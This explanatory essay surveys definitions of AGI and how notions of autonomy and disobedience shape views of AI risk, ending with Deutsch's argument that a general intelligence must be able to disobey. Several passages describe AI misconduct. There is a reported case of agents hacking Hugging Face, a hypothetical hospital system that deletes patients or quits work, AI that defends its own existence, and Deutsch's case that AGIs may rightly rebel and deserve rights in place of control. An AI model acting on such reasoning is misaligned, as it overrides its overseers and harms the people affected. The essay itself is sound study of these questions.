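# Definitions of AGI that include disobedience, and how they shape views of AI risk

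## What capability, autonomy and obedience mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, rather than at a single task such as chess. The term has no settled definition. Many researchers define it only by what the machine can do. Others also ask whether it has aims of its own, and a few hold that a general intelligence must be able to refuse human instructions.

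*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by ability alone. A machine counts as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". The paper scores machines using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. The score gives equal weight to ten areas, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, none of which covers where the machine's goals come from. The paper lists "Self-Sustaining AI" as a separate concept, meaning a machine that can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and that could arrive before or after AGI.

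In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that a truly general AI must identify and refine its goals without human intervention. They write that "it would have to know what it wants", and so it must be able to want things. They trace that ability to the way living organisms maintain themselves, and conclude that no ordinary computer program can have it.

Hendrycks and colleagues would count a machine as AGI if it passed every test they propose, even if it started work only when someone gave it a task and stopped when the task was done. Roli and colleagues would not, because every goal it had would come from somebody else. They would probably doubt that such a machine could exist, since they think a system without wants will also be bad at improvising, such as finding a new use for an object at hand. But that is a prediction about ability, and they allow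 in the same article that computers may reach "quite impressive and general abilities" and still fall short of AGI. To that extent the two groups disagree about the word, since the machine can do the same things under either definition.

A "bundled definition" of AGI makes self-chosen goals, refusal or rebellion part of general intelligence. The physicist Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives the bluntest example when he describes the goal as a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". At the other extreme, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, equate generality with "Work on Command". Their test case is a factory system that is told, in effect, to stop making X and start making Y to a given specification, while avoiding certain defects. The faster it can switch, using what it already knows, the more general its intelligence, so a machine that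 decided for itself what to assemble would do badly on this test.

### Capability and the two meanings of autonomy

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task. Operational autonomy is working for long stretches without human direction, towards a goal that people set. A designer can vary the two separately, but they are easy to confuse because people are more willing to let a more capable system work unsupervised.

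*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows how an AI agent's autonomy can change while its capability stays the same. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as browsing the web or running code, as well as producing text. In the paper's example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's underlying model, tools and computer are fixed, and only the user's role changes. At the lowest of five levels, the user runs the project, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request. At the middle level, the agent draws up the plan and carries it out, consulting the user about preferences and direction. At the highest level, the user only observes. A fairly weak agent can also run unattended if its task is simple enough.

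According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high "autonomy" score may show only that the agent did the task well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds that the field has no standard way to classify degrees of autonomy, and that more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight. Reduced oversight matters for safety even when nobody suspects the machine of having a will, because unsupervised mistakes continue for longer.

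Self-government is a stronger condition. It means choosing one's own goals, which is what philosophers usually mean by "autonomy". Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, compares the two usages. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it chooses the appropriate action on the road without human help, though its purpose, to get from one place to another safely and efficiently, is fixed. Kant's autonomous agent gives itself the law, so a car that was autonomous in his sense might give up driving to pursue knowledge. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction between "weak" and "strong" autonomy, and classifies many current AI systems as weakly autonomous.

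Totschnig reports that the predominant view in writing on the long-term risks of AI is that a rational machine would not change its final goal, because changing the goal is a poor way of achieving it. He thinks this view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are, and that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well come to revise its purpose. He claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone could build such a machine today. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to him, points out that he relies on values to explain how an agent would choose among goals, though it remains unclear what values are in computational terms.

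"Will" is no more precise than "autonomy". In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2026) proposes a modest reading with three conditions. The system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it has more than one course of action open to it, and those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. List expressly rejects the demand that an agent control everything that shaped its preferences, since no human could meet it. On this reading, a machine could apparently have free will while pursuing a goal that its owners gave it. Roli and colleagues ask for much more. Requiring AGI to have a will may therefore demand very little or an enormous amount, depending on whose account of the will the speaker has in mind. List does not try to settle whether any current system meets the three conditions.

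Robotics shows how far the ambiguity reaches into ordinary research. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers from four publication venues that used "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 235 stated or implied a definition. Another 238 used the word purely as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Among the papers with a definition, Kim and colleagues found six different meanings, and some papers used more than one:

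| Form of autonomy | What it measures | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far the human operator stays out of it while the robot runs | 178 |
| Shared | How far human and robot both steer | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides or makes moral judgements | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour nobody specified beforehand | 18 |
| Physical | How far the robot takes physical action, such as moving freely | 4 |
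| Intentional | How far the robot acts towards a goal that it represents internally | 3 |

An ordinary machine can be autonomous in one of these senses but not another. A robot that wanders at random with no operator has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. A game-playing robot that picks its moves in order to win has plenty of intentional autonomy, but it isn't self-governing, because somebody else decided that it should play.

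Studies that use different senses of autonomy can seem to contradict each other. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which more autonomy made people trust a robot more and another in which it made them trust the robot less. They suggest that both results can be true, because the first study seems to have measured how much people intervened and the second how sophisticated the robot's thinking was. This is plausible, though they did not test it. Only one of the 500 papers they reviewed used autonomy to mean the "ability to disregard human commands", the sense closest to disobedience, and free will seldom came up. The review suggests that a roboticist who calls a machine autonomous most likely means that nobody is operating it. But it covers one field and stops in July 2023, so it cannot show what people who write about AGI mean by the word.

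### Refusal, rule-breaking and rebellion

"Disobedience" also covers three kinds of behavior. Refusal is declining an instruction, whether by design or by the system's own choice. Rule-breaking for the task is overstepping a limit to achieve the goal that people assigned. Rebellion is acting against the people in charge to pursue the system's own goals.

Trainers can work hard to teach refusal. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, starts from guide dogs, which learn to stay put when a blind handler tells them to step into the path of a car. She wants robots and software to do the same, and describes the process in five steps. The machine holds a standing objective, such as keeping the handler safe. It interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan fits the standing objective. If not, it mediates by proposing another route, asking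 a question or, when it must, overriding the command. The machine doesn't need a goal of its own for any of this. The designers supply the standing objective, and Mirsky insists that they keep ultimate control.

Mirsky's scale of autonomy also has room for the other two kinds of disobedience. A warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire oversteps a limit but still serves its mission. Rule-breaking can be much less benign. Großmann (2026) recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 after recognising that nobody had intended the attack. At the top of the scale, no instructions or constraints remain to override, so a system can disobey only by rejecting its mission as a whole. If it is also hostile to the people in charge, this is rebellion, the only one of the three kinds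 that requires the system to have its own goals.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of disobedience a machine is showing, or whether it is disobeying at all. A factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor may look defiant, and so may a machine that has misread its instructions. Whether an act counts as disobedience also depends on who gave the order. A chatbot that declines a request because its developer trained it to do so disobeys the user but obeys the developer. Mirsky counts this as real disobedience from the user's side, which seems fair, but it is not evidence that developers are losing control of the machine.

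### Why an obedient system can still go wrong

Alignment means, roughly, that an AI system acts according to human intentions or values. Großmann, who is sceptical of the idea, notes that the choice of target matters a great deal, and cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Alignment is the same as obedience if the target is instructions, but the two can differ for any other target on the list.

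The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. One of its examples is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. This counts as misaligned because nobody intended such output, whether or not the chatbot was hostile to the user.

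Many cases of misalignment involve no disobedience. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), a robot told to pick up a bag of chips does so, but grips the bag so hard that it crushes the chips. An obedient system can also serve a bad purpose. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) explains that training a model to follow instructions does not by itself teach it to tell benign requests from malicious ones, and that the same method can produce a helpful tutorial or a phishing email.

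Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list, intending that patients get treated sooner. The system might fill cancelled appointments and open evening clinics. It might instead delete names from the list because that is quicker. If a manager with a target to meet ordered it to delete names, it might decline. It might also stop work for reasons of its own.

| | Result the hospital intended | Result the hospital did not intend |
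|---|---|---|
| **Follows the instruction** | Treats more patients, and the list shrinks | Strikes patients off, and the list shrinks |
| **Does not follow the instruction** | Refuses the manager's order, and patients keep their places | Stops work for reasons of its own, and patients wait longer |

Rebellion could only belong in the bottom right-hand cell, and even there a system that merely lost interest would not be acting against anyone. An obedient system, pursuing only the task it was given, harms the patients who vanish from the list. There is no separate cell for breaking rules to carry out a task. A system that broke into a neighbouring hospital's booking software to place patients there would be following its instruction while breaching a limit, and people at its own hospital would disagree about whether the hospital had intended the result.

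The table classifies episodes, which don't by themselves reveal a system's character. Großmann warns that a bad outcome does not prove misalignment and a good one does not rule it out. If the system books extra clinics and a flu outbreak then closes the ward, the list grows, but not because the system's aims were wrong. A system that would delete names whenever deletion was quicker might go a whole year without doing so because free appointments were plentiful. Großmann proposes fixing the intention beforehand and judging the system against it, since almost any harm can look "unintended" in hindsight.

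None of this depends on whether the hospital's system counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues might say that it does and Roli and colleagues that it does not, but the harm to the deleted patients would be the same. The definition matters because people reason from it. Someone who takes AGI to mean a machine with a will of its own is likely to picture the danger as revolt. They may then fear AI for that reason, or see no will in current systems and dismiss the warnings. None of these steps is necessary, since someone can believe that true AGI must be able to rebel and still worry about a hospital system that cannot. Lawmakers face the same question of definition when they decide whether a rule should depend on what a system can do, how long it runs unsupervised, or whether people can still stop it.

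## What published definitions of AGI require

Most of the prominent definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do. Some add that the system must work without supervision, and one comes close to requiring that the system have its own goals. None of the main definitions from researchers, companies and popular explainers requires that the system be able to refuse an order or rebel.

### From military planning to a formula

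The term "AGI" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that AGI and nanotechnology had consequences far beyond those the Pentagon was then considering. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reproduces his definition. It describes systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. If anything, the word "usable" suggests obedience, since an army has little use for a system that ignores its orders.

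In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the spread of the term AGI to frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. "General", as opposed to "narrow", described the range of a machine's abilities and had no bearing on whether it followed instructions. Morris and colleagues write that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who later popularised the term among computer scientists, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

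Legg later tried to make the underlying idea exact. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, looked for what they had in common, and arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score: the "universal intelligence" of the agent $\pi$.
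- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The sign $\sum$ means that the formula adds up results across all of them.
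- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description about a millionth.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.

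One environment described in "Universal Intelligence" is a game in which two coins are tossed repeatedly. The agent guesses how many heads will come up, and receives a dollar if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. To score highly, an agent must adjust like this across a vast number of different games, with the simplest counting most. Deep Blue would score very low because it plays only chess. A crude program that tallies which actions have earned rewards would do better, since it would learn at least a little in almost every game.

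The agent does not decide what earns the reward. Legg and Hutter describe reward as a signal from the environment, much as a trainer uses treats to show a dog which trick to perform. They consider the objection that in humans the signal is internal, as pain is, and so perhaps belongs inside the agent. They answer that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, the framework "would become meaningless", because a perfect agent could award itself the maximum. The formula therefore cannot score an agent that sets its own standard of success. An agent that ignored the reward to pursue its own project would usually score badly.

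They also reply to critics who object that their definition leaves out consciousness and free will. They write that such properties matter only if they measurably affect performance, and they accept that free will might. If it does, the score already includes that effect, so a separate requirement would add nothing.

The formula has limits as a definition of AGI. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so nobody can calculate the score. Legg and Hutter were also defining machine intelligence as a matter of degree, and they set no threshold above which an agent counts as "general".

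### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This is the most influential definition that includes autonomy, but it doesn't explain what the autonomy consists of. It is most naturally read as operational autonomy, because economically valuable work is work that somebody will pay for. A firm that pays for bookkeeping wants a system that keeps the books without help, not one that chooses its own goals.

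*Our vision for the future of AGI* repeats OpenAI's mission statement almost exactly, but describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy. If OpenAI had meant self-government by "highly autonomous", it would be strange to leave out so large a requirement when summarizing the same goal.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems on performance and generality, and leave autonomy out of the definition. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with skilled adults, and generality is the range of tasks it can do that well. A general system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. The level below "Competent" is "Emerging", for systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat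 better.

Morris and colleagues give autonomy its own scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. A more capable system "unlocks" the higher levels, but people still decide which to use. They write, "We may develop an AGI, but choose not to deploy it autonomously". They compare this with driving, where a learner will need a car that doesn't drive itself even when cars can drive themselves anywhere. They conclude that AGI "is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the framework highly for stating autonomy's role precisely.

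Two further details separate the framework from definitions that require revolt. Morris and colleagues do not require consciousness or sentience, since these concern a system's inner workings rather than what it can do. They also count asking a human for help when needed among the abilities required for generality, so a system that never consulted anyone would fall short, however capable it was otherwise. They assume that even a system at the highest level of autonomy acts in line with human aims and checks with people when needed.

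### Two definitions from 2025

The hardest definition to classify comes from *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI. Aguirre, a physicist, thinks "human-level" is a poor standard because people differ so much and because AI is far above them at some tasks and below them at others. He proposes reading AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that only humans currently have all three. A machine that had them could replace workers outright, while a system with only one or two would still need people.

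Aguirre explains autonomy as "independence of action", which sounds purely operational. Elsewhere he describes full AGI as working without needing help or oversight. He describes the autonomous agents that companies are developing as assistants to whom a user can delegate real tasks, and he writes of the user's role, "You tell it what to do, of course."

But he also lists the human capabilities in which AI systems still lagged, separating "agency", taking actions to pursue goals, from "self-direction", in which people "develop and pursue their own goals". He puts both under autonomy in his list of what autonomous general-purpose agents will need, so on that list, an AGI would be self-governing. He gives a 40 per cent chance that self-direction will reach human level through scaling up current techniques, 45 per cent through combining them with other known techniques, and 15 per cent through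 new techniques.

The list is probably a forecast of what it will take to build such agents, in which case the actual requirement is operational autonomy. Still, a reader could fairly conclude that the definition requires more than that. Aguirre doesn't require sentience or define AGI as rebellious. He argues that a superhuman system would be uncontrollable, but he presents this as a consequence of building one.

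Hendrycks and colleagues, who published a ten-part test of ability in October of the same year, did the opposite and named each worrying property separately. Besides Self-Sustaining AI, they define "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without human input, and "Replacement AI", which does almost every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who fears a general intelligence that can also sustain itself can use their terms to describe it as both AGI and Self-Sustaining AI.

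One small part of the test by Hendrycks and colleagues even rewards a kind of compliance. Its long-term memory section includes "Personalization Adherence", which is remembering the rules, preferences or corrections for a particular setting and applying them consistently without a reminder. A machine that ignored corrections would lose marks, and one that refused to take the tests would presumably score zero, whatever its abilities.

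### Popular explainers

Many people will first meet the term in an explainer. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024, updated July 2026) defines AGI as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". Bergmann and Downie describe consciousness as "a higher bar" that some people set for AGI, and write that whether self-awareness is necessary "remains unsettled".

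That higher bar comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". Searle was arguing against the view, and he wrote before anyone spoke of AGI. Morris and colleagues include strong AI in their survey of definitions but reject it as impractical because there is no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Bergmann and Downie largely agree, and explain that people confuse strong AI with AGI because they usually take consciousness to be either a precondition of general intelligence or a result of it.

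Other introductions add autonomy without saying which kind. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Artificial General Intelligence* describes AGI as learning and applying knowledge across domains "with full autonomy", and treats "superintelligence" as a synonym. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024), which compares chatbots with human literacy and education levels, lists autonomy as a key characteristic and explains it as making decisions and acting "without human intervention". This explanation fits a system that runs unattended, and the glossary's "full autonomy" could mean the same or much more.

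### What changed in 2026

Google DeepMind has moved further towards testing ability with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which it presents as the successor to its levels. The paper sets out a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. The company developed the taxonomy because, in its view, existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

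Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that new principles from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, give less prominence to a future AGI than the company's Charter did and more to the question of power. OpenAI's *Our principles* still uses the term, mentioning a possible need to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems.

One definition, from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, is commercial. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing a 2024 press report, write that the two companies had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Aguirre, citing leaked documents, gives the same figure but calls it revenue, which is a much easier target because a company can take in $100 billion and still lose money. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. A perfectly obedient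 system could also meet either version of the definition as easily as a wilful one.

### How the definitions compare

In the table below, "required" and "not required" give each publication's position on a property, and a dash means that its definition doesn't mention the property.

| Definition | Capability | Operational autonomy | Self-government | Consciousness | Refusal or rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
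| Gubrud, 1997 | Required | – | – | – | – |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Required | Implied: the agent picks every action | Ruled out: reward comes from outside | Not required | – |
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | Required | Required | – | – | – |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Required | On a separate scale | – | Not required | – |
| *Have We Reached AGI?*, 2024 | Required | Required | – | – | – |
| Bergmann and Downie (IBM), 2024, updated 2026 | Required | – | – | Left open | – |
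| Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, undated | Required | Required | Unclear: "full autonomy" | – | – |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Required | Required | Unclear: on his list of needed abilities | Not required | – |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Required | A separate concept | – | – | – |

The last column is empty because none of the definitions in the table requires disobedience. Definitions such as Deutsch's, with its "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", would belong there. Roli and colleagues think an AGI must know what it wants, so their definition would belong in the self-government column. Both definitions bundle these traits with intelligence. Aguirre's definition and the Rutgers entry are borderline. People often quote OpenAI's Charter in discussions of machine autonomy, but it requires only that an AGI work without supervision.

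A definition is a test that other people apply, and nobody applying these could disqualify a system for being obedient. A dash is only weak evidence of what an author believes. Gubrud, for example, may have had views about machines having wills of their own that he left out of a sentence on military usefulness.

### How "autonomous" comes to mean "disobedient"

Readers can easily mistake the weaker requirement for the stronger one because the word "autonomous" is used for both. The Charter uses the phrase "highly autonomous systems" but doesn't say that these systems must answer to nobody, refuse requests or rebel. Someone who reads "autonomous" in the philosophers' sense may take the phrase to mean machines that answer to nobody. They may then expect such machines to refuse requests, since anyone with their own goals will sometimes reject other people's, and to rebel, since rebellion is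 a more extreme form of refusal.

Press coverage has contributed to the confusion over what definitions of AGI require. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the Charter's definition correctly, but explained it as a wish to make machines "smarter than people", under a headline about "real intelligence". The article's web address includes "sentient machines", although the quoted definition doesn't mention sentience, the capacity to feel.

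Comparing machines with people can also bring the idea of a will into definitions of AGI. Nearly every definition uses human beings as the yardstick, and because human beings have wills, this can lead people to assume that a machine at "human level" must have one too. This seems to be how self-direction got into Aguirre's list of things people can do and machines could not. Hendrycks and colleagues also start from people, but they use only the abilities that intelligence tests measure, and testers take the candidate's willingness for granted.

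The Google DeepMind paper is careful, but its abstract lists "levels of AGI performance, generality, and autonomy" as if the three were on a par, so readers could take autonomy to be part of the definition. The paper later makes clear that performance and generality define AGI, while autonomy describes how people choose to use it. Surveys of what laypeople mean by AGI are better evidence of how many readers make this mistake than the wording of definitions.

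### A term without a settled meaning

Coding these texts carefully may make the term seem more precise than it is. Verdicts on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, differ widely. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that it and its rivals were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of the time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 at 57 per cent, where 100 per cent is AGI. In March 2025, Aguirre could not name any system that qualified as full AGI.

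Some critics think rewording the definitions won't fix this. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems require different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners for related reasons. She considers AGI little more than a good marketing slogan. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues, against Hendrycks and colleagues, that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way. It also dismisses the Google DeepMind definition as unachievable with finite resources, and favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead.

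Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace the disagreement to values. Calling behaviour intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval, so people who value different things will define intelligence differently. OpenAI's definition gives priority to paid work. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which ranks mental work above manual work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see nothing wrong with such choices, but they object when companies present them as purely technical. Another issue is who applies the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Google DeepMind wrote its own levels and that benchmark selection, certification and any later revision remain tied to the company.

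Published definitions of AGI do disagree, but mostly about matters other than whether the system has a will of its own. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that differ in the level of performance they require, from reliability "comparable to" human intelligence to outdoing "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill. Other disputes concern which tasks count, whether the system needs a body, and whether earnings are a fair measure. A person could take any side in these disputes and still think an obedient machine might qualify as AGI.

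The wording still has practical effects. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation that fits every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". Mitchell said that the terms people use influence how they think about these systems. According to the same article, people might be slower to humanise machines or to fear an AI apocalypse if AGI had a name like "advanced complex information processing".

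Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention an argument that whether a machine needs human-like inner processes to match human results is an empirical question, and that a definition is a bad way to settle it. The same argument applies to whether a machine needs a will. Roli and colleagues predict that a system without wants will be poor at improvising. If they are right, such a system will fail tests of improvisation, and the failure will count against it under a definition based on ability. Under a bundled definition, the prediction can never be proved wrong, because a machine that improvised superbly on command would not count as AGI.

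## The argument that a general intelligence must be able to disobey

Deutsch argues that nothing could think at a human level without being able to disobey. He bases this on a theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. If Deutsch is right, an obedient AGI is impossible, and even definitions of AGI that mention only ability implicitly require a will.

### From explanation to disobedience

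Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. In one of his examples, a prehistoric learner watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. Copying the movements is not enough, so the learner has to guess what the elder is trying to achieve and how each step helps. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that no other living ape could imitate new and complex behaviour in this way, and that no AI could either. He thinks human-level intelligence consists of this kind of understanding, so an AGI would need it too.

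Most first guesses are wrong, so a thinker needs a way to correct them and a supply of new ones. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for adjusting confidence in a hypothesis as evidence comes in, can only choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them. Popper argued that people meet both needs by making bold conjectures and then criticising them. Deutsch holds that every thinking thing, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally this way.

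He then applies the same idea to goals. "Objectives are ideas like any others", he writes, and a thinker invents and improves them as it goes along. A programmer who fixes a testable objective and trains a program to meet it has therefore ruled out some ideas before the program starts. An AGI would have to be free to consider any idea and to choose among ideas by its own criteria. Nobody could prove in advance that it would never have a particular idea, and it could reject whatever its makers wanted from it. Elementary textbooks describe the computer as a TOM, a "Totally Obedient Moron", and Deutsch's "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", or DATA, is meant as the opposite.

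Deutsch's main illustration is chess. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide not to play, give up a winning line halfway through for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't have any of these ideas, and Deutsch writes that this "disability is the very means by which it plays chess".

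Deutsch's evidence that obedience stifles thought comes from human prehistory. People who could think existed for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress, and he infers that their cultures trained children so thoroughly to conform that nobody aspired to anything new. He accepts that small populations also slow progress, but denies that this was ever the biggest factor, because ancient Athens made rapid progress despite being tiny beside the rest of the world. This is a bold conjecture of the kind Popper admired, but little archaeological evidence could confirm it. Even if it is true, it concerns people who were terrorised into wanting nothing new, which is much more severe than being given a task.

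The step from free thought to disobedience is the weakest part of the argument. Naval and Brett Hall discussed it with Deutsch in *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview from the days of GPT-4. Hall suggested that every advance in physics is "a kind of disobedience", because the physicist refuses to accept part of the existing theory. Deutsch agreed, and said you can see it when you submit the paper to the referees. But rejecting an accepted idea is different from declining a person's instruction. Quanta Magazine reports on a mathematical object that people had struggled to find, arguably because of an influential 1996 paper's claim that it couldn't exist. Mathematicians could reject that claim without disobeying anyone. Similarly, a research student whose supervisor tells her to find the mistake in a theory can overturn the theory by following the instruction.

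Deutsch would reply that the student could also have dropped the project, and that a mind unable to do so would be a worse mind. That may be true of students, but a designer of machines might fix only the goal and leave open every idea about how to reach it, including ideas that contradict the textbooks. Deutsch has to show that fixing the goal severely limits the search for ways to reach it. The chess example doesn't show this, because a chess program is also restricted in the methods it can use.

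### A property with no test

Deutsch asks the reader to imagine disobedience as a compulsory school subject, with an exam at the end of term. A pupil who disobeys because the teacher asked them to is obeying. Similarly, developers who rewarded a program for disobedience would be training it to do what they reward. Deutsch concludes that the usual method of setting a measurable objective and training towards it cannot produce an AGI. He expects that any testing during development may be counterproductive, or even immoral, as he thinks it is in children's education.

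Deutsch told Naval that he had tried a version of the experiment by ordering ChatGPT to disobey him. It tried to comply but couldn't understand what he was asking for. It neither refused nor explained that its programming forbade disobedience. On another occasion, he wanted a picture of Socrates sitting among his friends, and the software kept making Socrates taller than everyone else even after he told it not to. Hall joked that it was being disobedient. Deutsch replied, "If only", since he doesn't count a misunderstanding as disobedience. Hall also remarked that if OpenAI's programmers ever produced a chatbot that refused to chat, it might very well be an AGI, but they would throw it away as a failed program.

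Hall's remark points to a practical difficulty with Deutsch's definition. An AGI that refuses everything can look identical to a program that has crashed, so a search for AGI using his definition could succeed without anyone noticing. Deutsch, like Turing, supposes that people will know an AGI when they see one, but he says this ability is only partial and doesn't help anyone build one.

Sam Altman of OpenAI put a more definite case to David Deutsch in a public conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. In Altman's example, GPT-8 works out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and can tell the story of how it did so. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him as saying that the story would include "why it decided to work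 on that". Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports a reply in which he explained further. He wrote that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is less about turning prompts into output than about "choosing motivations".

Altman's last condition is therefore the one that matters most to Deutsch. If a user had asked the system to solve quantum gravity, the honest answer to "why did you decide to work on that?" would be that somebody asked. But a language model could claim to have chosen the problem out of interest whether or not it had. Judges would need evidence beyond the system's own account to know how it came to work on the problem.

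### Rights instead of control

Deutsch accepts the comparison between a machine that can refuse orders and the slave revolts of robot fiction. He thinks building an AGI that could not help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child without the capacity to choose a path in life. Such an AGI would be entitled to rebel, he argues, and sooner or later some would. He concludes that the way to avoid a robot apocalypse is to give AGIs full "human" rights and the same membership of the culture as everyone else.

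Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some humans are. But he says most people in an open society don't obey the law out of fear, and he sees no reason why AGIs raised in one should be different. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that nobody can punish a machine that keeps backups of itself. Deutsch answers that a running copy needs hardware, which costs money, so courts could fine an AGI much as they fine people. In *The Deutsch Files III*, with Naval (2024), he says that an AGI that didn't own its computer would be a slave, and that one that copied itself would have to share its memory and processor with the copy or buy a second machine. He thinks "a bit of goodwill" can settle whether the two should then have one vote or two.

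Deutsch also denies that AGIs would outthink people in ways people could never match. Any universal computer can emulate any other, so a human brain can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory, and technology can supply more of both. This argument is about what is possible in principle. It has little bearing on the period that presumably worries people, when AGIs might already have faster hardware and people might not yet.

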